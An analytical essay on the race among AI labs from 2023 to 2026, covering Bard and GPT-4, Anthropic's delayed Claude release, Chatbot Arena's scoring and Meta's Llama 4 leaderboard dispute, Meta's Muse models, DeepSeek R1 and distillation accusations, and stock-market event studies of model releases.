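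Google's first product, Bard, made the company look weaker than it was. Bard initially ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Google had described a much larger model, PaLM, almost a year earlier but did not use it in the first Bard. The public was therefore comparing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, with one well short of Google's best. News of a code red added to the impression that Google was behind, because it showed that Google's own managers thought they were losing.

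In February 2023, people probably overestimated OpenAI's lead, because they judged Google's laboratory by its weakest chatbot. But the lead was more than a matter of marketing. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and almost eleven months passed before the public could use a Google model with similar scores.

### Did anyone take Anthropic's signal?

In October 2023, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Toner and two colleagues asked how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. They sorted costly signals by how the sender pays:

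- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays from the start, for instance by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender goes on paying in the future, as with continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

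The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" described Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost, because the company accepted the loss of future revenue. It argued that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It also argued that OpenAI's long document on GPT-4's dangers was a less effective signal, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

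Toner was still on OpenAI's board, and Altman reprimanded her, writing in an email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", according to Futurism. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he said the paper put the company at risk. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts a New Yorker source's claim that he then set board members against one another to force her out. The writer Gwern, whom Willison quotes, thought the paper was a pretext, because removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority to choose new directors.

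The board dismissed Altman on November 17. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid, and it didn't mention the paper. The argument about Claude's release date can't be said to have caused his dismissal, but Altman's complaint shows that he thought a rival's reputation for caution could hurt him.

Calling the delay a costly signal is questionable, because few people outside Anthropic knew in the summer of 2022 that there was a Claude to release, and Anthropic told the public only after ChatGPT had shown how valuable a chatbot could be. Amodei may have had some idea of what Anthropic was giving up, but even OpenAI's staff didn't foresee their own success, so the decision looks like a sacrifice mostly in hindsight.

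People who worried about AI safety still believed the signal, and Perrigo found that many of them gave Amodei more credit than his rivals because of it. It may also have helped Anthropic recruit. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling very capable systems, left for Anthropic in May 2024. But Leike complained that OpenAI had denied his team the resources it promised, which would have been reason enough to leave even if he didn't admire what Anthropic did in 2022.

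Rival companies could have slowed the race but did not. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Only Anthropic cooperated, and the reported rumor about Claude may even have led OpenAI to move faster.

Perrigo thinks the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has called it "very commercially expensive" and said that it probably gave away the lead in consumer AI but gained the world a few months, according to NDTV. Both estimates assume that an earlier Claude would have been received much as ChatGPT was, which is doubtful. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic no longer had to worry about starting a race, yet it took another 15 weeks to release Claude, and then mainly to businesses. It didn't open a website for ordinary users until July 2023. A company of 50 people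 with no consumer product may not have been ready for a hit. The delay probably lost Anthropic a chance at the consumer market, but it did no lasting damage to its models or its sales to businesses, since by late 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch's index and ahead of it in revenue.

### The claim that the leaders could not be caught

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise up to $5 billion. In a pitch to investors obtained by TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A month earlier, Anthropic had publicly warned about competitive races in *Core views on AI safety*. A company can fear a race and still believe it has to win. But Anthropic also had an obvious reason to make the prediction, because investors who accepted it would have to invest immediately or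 miss the chance for good. It also risked little by making a forecast about 2026 in 2023.

GPT-4 was an early test of whether being ahead in AI makes it easier to stay ahead. It kept its measured lead for about a year, a long time in this industry, until Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Perrigo describes Claude 3 as by some measures the most capable public system of its time, though OpenAI had updated GPT-4 by then, and the newer version had higher reported scores on some tests. Anthropic, a much smaller company, caught up even though OpenAI had very favorable conditions for keeping its lead, with the most popular chatbot and billions of dollars from Microsoft.

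If the prediction meant that one company would pull away from the others, it was also wrong about the years it named. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs. The lead changed again within weeks.

Anthropic's claim could still be right on a more generous reading. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, and the two that shared first place in November 2026 had both been building frontier models since 2022. Perhaps newcomers can't catch the leaders, even though the leaders can catch each other. The "subsequent cycles" have also barely begun, so it will take several more years to judge this reading fairly.

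## Leaderboards, Llama 4 and Meta's attempts to catch up, 2023–2026

By the time GPT-4 lost its lead in 2024, the industry had a public ranking of its models. In April 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could compare two AI models and vote for the better one. The site was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena. Meta's high ranking there became an embarrassment for the company in 2025, and it then spent heavily trying to catch up with the leaders.

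### How the Arena turns votes into scores

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both, and only then sees the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

A simple average of wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a score and predicts every vote from the difference between two scores. On the Arena's scale, which imitates chess ratings, the prediction is

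share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) ÷ 400)).

The site's software looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely.

If A leads B by 100 points, A should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, of the votes. With a lead of 10 points, A should win only 51.4%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

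A 10-point lead is hard to tell from luck. It means the higher-scoring model is expected to win 51.4% of its comparisons with the other, and the two would have to be compared about 4,600 times before that share differed from 50% by more than the usual 95% margin of error. The Arena therefore calculates a range for each score and ranks each model only by how many rivals have a range entirely above its own, so several models can share first place, and a company can truthfully claim it with a lower score than a rival's.

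### What the votes measure

The votes show which answer people prefer when they read two side by side. Companies want to know this, and multiple-choice exams can't measure it. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' judgments.

But the average conversation in their data had only 1.3 turns, so the votes are weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long piece of work. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, and its users were disproportionately software developers, as Singh, Nan and colleagues noted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but no mention of Chaucer.

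Voters may also reward style. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of the site's version for image questions, attributes the top open model's score largely to how it wrote its answers. Voters don't have to check facts, so a confident wrong answer can beat a cautious correct one. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the Arena's published data does not identify voters, and one person may have voted many times.

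### First place as an advertisement

Companies still treated the ranking as proof of leadership. On November 14, 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place. OpenAI's updated GPT-4o overtook it on November 20, and Google regained the lead the next day with another version of Gemini. On March 4, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached first place.

Singh and colleagues argue that Google was probably testing several versions at once, since it could hardly have developed two winning models within a week. That seems right, but the shared first place in March is weaker evidence because the Arena's generous rule for ties could also have produced it.

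The press followed the ranking too, and the Wall Street Journal called the Arena the AI industry's obsession. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. How much scores affect investment is less clear. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which investors fund developers with high scores, which gives every developer more reason to chase scores. But the paper's simulation assumes that investors do this, so its results can't show that they do.

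### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced Behemoth, a larger model still in training. In a launch post that Willison reproduces, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

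The version of Maverick that people could download was different from the one Meta had submitted to LMArena. Within days, users accused Meta of manipulating the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers in these matches were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

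LMArena then tested the ordinary version of Maverick. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A social media post included in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

Meta said that it often tried different variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality", according to AINews. An executive denied the accusation of manipulation, Neowin reported. In Meta's defense, the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, as even Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* conceded. But Al-Dahle had cited the score in a sentence about the released model's value for money, so most readers would have assumed the score was that model's. Google had done something similar in 2023, when it advertised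 Gemini Ultra's exam score beside a GPT-4 score obtained by a different method.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest that Meta was almost 11 months behind Google when it released Maverick. Maverick scored 132 and ranked 15th of 101 models at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a week earlier, scored 144.6. The 11-month estimate assumes that scores rise by 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was nearly seven months old by then, also scored higher than Maverick.

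In the theoretical models of races, a follower can give up, work harder or take fewer precautions. A follower can also tune its model to the ranking, as Meta did with Llama 4. A company can adapt a chatbot to the tastes of Arena voters far faster than it can close an 11-month gap with its rivals. But users could download Maverick and compare it with the advertised model, so the advantage lasted only a few days.

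### How much private testing helps

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million matches, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let developers test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main site in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 on the main site between January and March.

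Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted one of their own models twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

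LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference could be noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit that noise if it can hide the lower score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because the best of 10 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points between versions, and the second only 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11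 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena's estimate is plausible for identical versions of a model. With 3,000 votes, chance typically shifts a score by about six points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score roughly 14 points too high. This error also shrinks as new people vote.

LMArena's answer doesn't address the Llama 4 case. Meta's experimental version did well because voters preferred its style, and more votes would have confirmed that. LMArena wrote that it was good for developers to find their best models this way, but customers benefit only if they get the model that won. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

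Singh and colleagues also argued that the Arena favored large companies. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The data includes users' questions, which developers can use for training. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on 500 Arena questions against a Llama model of similar size. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a training mix that was 70% Arena data. Scores on the MMLU exam fell slightly, so the models had improved on Arena questions without becoming more capable in general.

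LMArena replied that the experiment was judged by another AI model rather than by human voters, so the result might not carry over to the real site. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but training on real Arena questions probably helps at least a little with later ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. But it promised to say explicitly in future that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

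Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes competing models, and they disclosed this. LMArena also had an interest, because it depends on large developers to supply the models. The count of 27 versions is the most solid finding on either side, because LMArena listed its factual objections to the paper one by one and didn't include the count.

### Meta starts again

Meta never released Behemoth. Al-Dahle's post said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. It left out OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better than Behemoth. Meta risked little by making the claim, because nobody outside the company could use the model.

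In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from its rivals with very large pay offers. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making Meta look desperate. The timing suggests that the reception of Llama 4 prompted the deal and the hiring.

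The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, a year after Llama 4. The lab had rebuilt Meta's AI software "from the ground up" in nine months, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Throwing away so much earlier work is better evidence that Meta knew it was behind than any public statement.

Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 18 for Maverick. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did better, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Muse Spark was weaker at multi-step office tasks done by an AI agent. Fortune (2026) reported that it led its rivals on a difficult health test but trailed them on PhD-level science questions, scoring 89.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.3%. This time Meta admitted that its model was weak at coding and long agent tasks.

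Meta also kept the weights private, after years of arguing for open models. The Decoder inferred that the reason was financial, because Meta's spending had to start paying for itself. That inference is sensible, since a company that gives away its weights lets other businesses sell access to its model. *Life After Llama* also treats the closed release as a change of strategy.

New versions followed quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said in July that Muse Spark 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning, but it claimed to beat only older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only on some tests. Arena voters placed Muse Spark 1.1 sixth, with 1,490 points, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

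On October 12, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta claims in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that both models achieve state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks. An independent test gives this claim some support. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

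Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only inside its coding assistant, to subscribers paying $50 or $200 a month, and sold developers access to the weaker Muse Wonder, according to Diario TI's *Meta lanza Muse Wonder y limita Wonder Full a dos planes*. A business that saw Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 and signed up for the developer service would have got a different model. The difference was still clearer than in the Llama 4 case, because Meta gave the two versions different names.

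Three days later, Meta published the weights of another model, calling it "the most capable US open-weight model to date" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The claim covered only US models, so Chinese models could still be stronger. Meta was now releasing the weights of a second-tier model while keeping its best one closed. In November, it added Muse Ember, a small, cheap model that tied with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

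### What the money bought

Meta closed most of the gap. Its lag on Epoch's index was almost 11 months when Maverick came out. A year later, Muse Spark scored 154 against 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of about three and a half months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That site had not yet confirmed the score with Epoch AI, so the later figure is less certain. The two-point gap in October came from a different index and does not convert into months at the same rate.

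These comparisons also cover only released models. When Muse Spark appeared, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model called Mythos and OpenAI was rumored to be close behind, so The Decoder thought Meta could remain behind.

Trying to catch up was very expensive even for Meta. Its capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier (Gerut, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). Its business generated $32.8 billion in cash over the same three months, $2.1 billion less than its capital spending. Meta (2026) expected capital spending of between $135 billion and $145 billion for the full year. Some of the computing power this money buys serves its advertising and social networks, so these figures overstate what it spent on catching up.

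Meta had reason to keep competing, even though a follower this far behind would quit in the simplest patent-race models. Its advertising business could pay for years of losses, and no single company was going to take the whole market.

xAI's path was almost the reverse of Meta's. It was founded in 2023 and shared first place in the Arena less than two years later, then slipped back. Despite its parent company's huge data center, Grok 4.5's gap to Anthropic's best model in July 2026 came to about seven months on Epoch's index. By September, the two followers had reached much the same place. Artificial Analysis (2026) treated Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 as peers, but Grok cost about 70% more for each task in its test.

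Neither case shows that money alone can buy a lead. Meta had plenty of money before Llama 4, and afterward it also changed its staff and how it built models. One restart at one company is not enough to separate the effects of spending, staff and methods.

Meta's reputation recovered faster with investors than with people who compare models. Meta released a personal assistant, also called Muse, in September 2026. Its success helped Meta's shares have their best month since 2022, according to Ekonomist's *Gelirleri yüzde 26 arttı, hisseleri coştu* (2026), which cites CNBC. Muse Wonder did not yet exist, so investors seem to have responded more to a popular product than to a high score. Zuckerberg then told shareholders that Muse Wonder was "our first frontier model", a description The Decoder had already applied to Muse Spark in April. Even so, both commentators who described a two-way race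 around the end of November left Meta out.

In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company with far less money than Meta.

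## DeepSeek's R1 and the market's view of fast followers, 2025–2026

A fast follower reaches a capability soon after the leader, often at lower cost. DeepSeek became the best-known example when it released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download its weights and use them with almost no restrictions.

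Engineers noticed R1 immediately, about a week before the public did. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US rankings, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost about $590 billion in market value.

### How close R1 was to o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, a little over four months before DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the company's paper on the model, compared R1 with a December version of o1 that was five weeks old when R1 came out.

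| Test | OpenAI o1 (December) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming but trailed it on science and factual knowledge. Its 0.6-point lead on the mathematics test is not meaningful, because it equals about a fifth of one question on a 30-question exam. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies' testing methods may have differed slightly. Arena voters provided some independent support on January 24, when R1 tied for first place with o1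 and an experimental Gemini after an adjustment for writing style.

Both lags are measured only against models OpenAI had released. The company had announced o3 in December 2024, with a score of 96.7% on the same mathematics test, but customers could not use it yet.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The cost widely quoted in January 2025, $5.576 million, was the figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier for V3, the model from which it made R1. It covers the computing for the final training run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes wages, and it is based on a rental rate for the chips rather than what DeepSeek paid to own them.

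The reported cost of training V3 also excluded the further training that turned it into R1. A revised version of the R1 paper later put the cost of that training at $294,000, or 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

Together the two sums come to about $5.9 million. Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites, estimated the computing cost of GPT-4 at $79 million and of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Those estimates also cover only computing, so the comparison is fairer than critics sometimes suggest, although GPT-4 was nearly two years older and methods had improved for everyone. The bigger problem is that most of DeepSeek's figures came from the company itself, and later analysts doubted them.

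R1's price gave customers firmer evidence. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. A low price is more credible than a claim about training, because a company that sells below cost loses money on every sale. DeepSeek could have accepted such losses for publicity, but other companies could download R1 and measure what it cost to run.

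### Whether OpenAI changed its plans

On January 27, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't say which ones, so the promise committed OpenAI to little. The only way to check it is to compare OpenAI's launches with what it had said about its release plans before R1.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on January 31, on the schedule it had announced before R1 came out. Altman had said on December 20 that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on January 17, three days before R1, he repeated that it was about two weeks away. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) nonetheless described the release as a response to DeepSeek.

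Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, followed on February 2, and GPT-4.5 on February 27. OpenAI had given no public date for either before R1, so the company may have released them earlier than planned. The full o3 arrived later than planned. In December, Altman had expected to release it shortly after o3-mini. In February he cancelled it as a separate product, but he then changed his mind, and o3 came out on April 16. GPT-5 followed on August 7.

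These dates don't show a change of plan. OpenAI may have brought a launch forward by a few weeks, but only its internal schedules could prove it.

R1 seems to have had more effect on what OpenAI gave away. On January 23, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. Mercer and colleagues reported two price cuts within days. On January 31, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August it released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since 2019. Taboga considers gpt-oss partly a response to Chinese competition. That is plausible, though Meta had been giving away strong models for two years without the same reaction.

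### How a follower closes the gap

As soon as a leader announces a result, followers learn that it is possible. OpenAI didn't publish how it had trained o1, but from September 2024 every rival knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the money.

Older publications supplied some of the method. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), its own simplification of one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt then gets a score:

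advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The older algorithm usually needs a second model of similar size to judge progress, while GRPO uses the average reward instead.

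In a trial called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used this method without human-written worked examples, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then published the recipe, so developers following DeepSeek could start from it.

Design and hardware can also lower costs. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. A latecomer can usually buy chips that do more computation per dollar than the leader's did. DeepSeek had less of this advantage because American export rules limited it to the H800, a restricted chip that Nvidia made for China.

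Knowledge also spreads between developers when staff change jobs. Meta hired from its rivals after Llama 4, and DeepSeek lost staff too. The R1 paper marks at least five of its contributors as having left, and one of them, Luo Fuli, later joined Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models.

The most disputed way for followers to catch up is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's answers to make smaller models that reasoned well. A company can also distill a rival's model by asking it millions of questions.

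Taboga doubts that this is enough to copy a frontier model. A student that has seen only the teacher's good work doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a chance p of going wrong at each step, independent of the other steps, then

chance of at least one mistake in T steps = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

Copying a leader's model is likely to fail on long tasks if the follower does nothing else. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. Leaders also hide much of their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. But a follower can copy first and then use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, to teach the model to recover from errors. R1's training began with a few thousand examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning started.

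### Accusations of copying

On January 29, 2025, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models, but published no detailed evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek,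 other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

DeepSeek's share was small but not necessarily trivial. The company used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, so 150,000 good ones could help at that stage. They could not have replaced the 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to train the base model. Anthropic's figures do not show that Claude's answers went into R1.

DeepSeek's fullest answer is in an appendix to the R1 paper, where Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained the base model, V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denied adding such text on purpose. This is believable, since the web contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing by 2024, but outsiders can't check the data.

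The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Taboga wrote in October that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied using the kind of data Anthropic described.

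The accusers had something to gain, because a rival that got its abilities by copying looks less like an equal. Anthropic also argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls, which it had long supported. The charge could still be true, and Anthropic's counts are specific enough to take seriously as evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk. But the counts don't measure how much those answers improved anyone's model.

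### How an event study works

Investors' reactions to R1 seem to offer a direct measure of what people believed about the race. Economists study such reactions with an event study, which asks how far a share price moved beyond what it would have done anyway. The simplest version estimates the expected return from the share's past relationship with the whole market:

expected return = a + b × market return

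abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

Nvidia fell 17.0% on January 27, 2025, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market (b = 2, with a = 0), its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return was −14%. This correction is imperfect because Nvidia's own fall lowered the index.

The researcher also has to choose a window, the days over which to add up the abnormal returns. A short window can miss a slow reaction, while a long one includes the effects of unrelated news. In R1's case, American markets were closed on January 20 for a holiday, and a window covering the next two trading days would have ended on January 22, before the crash.

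### R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared prices around the two Chinese releases. He reports price changes without subtracting an expected return, so this is only loosely an event study.

| | R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
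| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell equally both times, but different companies took the losses. Taboga argues that investors learned something about costs from R1. If a good model needed so little computing, AI companies might buy fewer chips. Investors didn't learn this from Kimi K3, because Moonshot priced it at $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but far above Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, so they learned that there was another serious supplier near the top of the market.

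This fits the pattern well, but two episodes are too few to establish it. Both happened during earnings season, and the July window also included a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga makes no causal claim. Within days, Anthropic overtook K3 with Claude Opus 5, which led some commentators to suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve.

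### Open and closed releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. Its main outcome is the yield on US government bonds, because in theory long-term interest rates rise when people expect much faster growth. Björkegren measured changes from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, relative to the trend of the whole period.

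Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups was strong, but the evidence for the rise around open releases was weaker.

The windows overlap, which is a weakness. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, about twice as many as the period contained, so most days fall in several windows. Björkegren's regression separates the releases' effects by assuming that they simply add up. He also has to assume that companies don't choose release dates in a way that is connected with other market news. The gap between open and closed releases remained when he used windows of five days on either side, but it was smaller.

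His results are little evidence of who is ahead. Yield movements did not depend on how close a model was to the frontier or on whether an open model was Chinese. Technology shares seemed to do worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but most of those differences could be due to chance, and some disappeared or reversed when he included 2025.

### Twenty-nine frontier releases

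Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, came closest to the textbook method. They measured how strongly each American share moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around the dates of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of 36 releases by other developers.

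The table shows the most exposed companies' advantage from the day of a release to five trading days later. The number in brackets is the estimate divided by its standard error, which economists usually want to be about 2 or more.

| Expected return subtracted | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Based on the market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
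| Based on five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The last row also adjusts for factors such as a company's size, profitability and recent share price performance. This removes nearly half of the frontier effect, which is a good reason to be careful with unadjusted figures like Taboga's.

Borri and colleagues conclude that frontier releases matter more than other releases. The estimates point that way, but if the two groups are independent, the difference between them in the last row is about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Prices also began to move before frontier releases, possibly because news leaked.

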